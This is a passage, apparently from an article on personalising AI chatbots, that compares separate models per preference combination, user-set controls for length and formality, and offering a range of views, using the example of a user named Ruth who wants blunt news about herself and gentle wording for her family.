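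But the number of models needed grows quickly when people differ in more ways. With four settings for each of five features, a company would need 1,024 models to cover every combination. Separate controls would be more practical for features such as length and formality, which users can set. They work less well for preferences that depend on the situation, such as Ruth's wish for blunt news about herself and gentle wording for her family.

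A chatbot can also present a range of views and let the user choose. This suits contested questions such as whether to legalize cannabis, because it exposes people to opinions they might not have looked for. It can mislead if the evidence clearly favors one side, and it is less useful when the system has to choose a single action. If the chatbot shows Ruth both the blunt and the softened reply, she will have read the blunt one before she can decide she doesn't want it.
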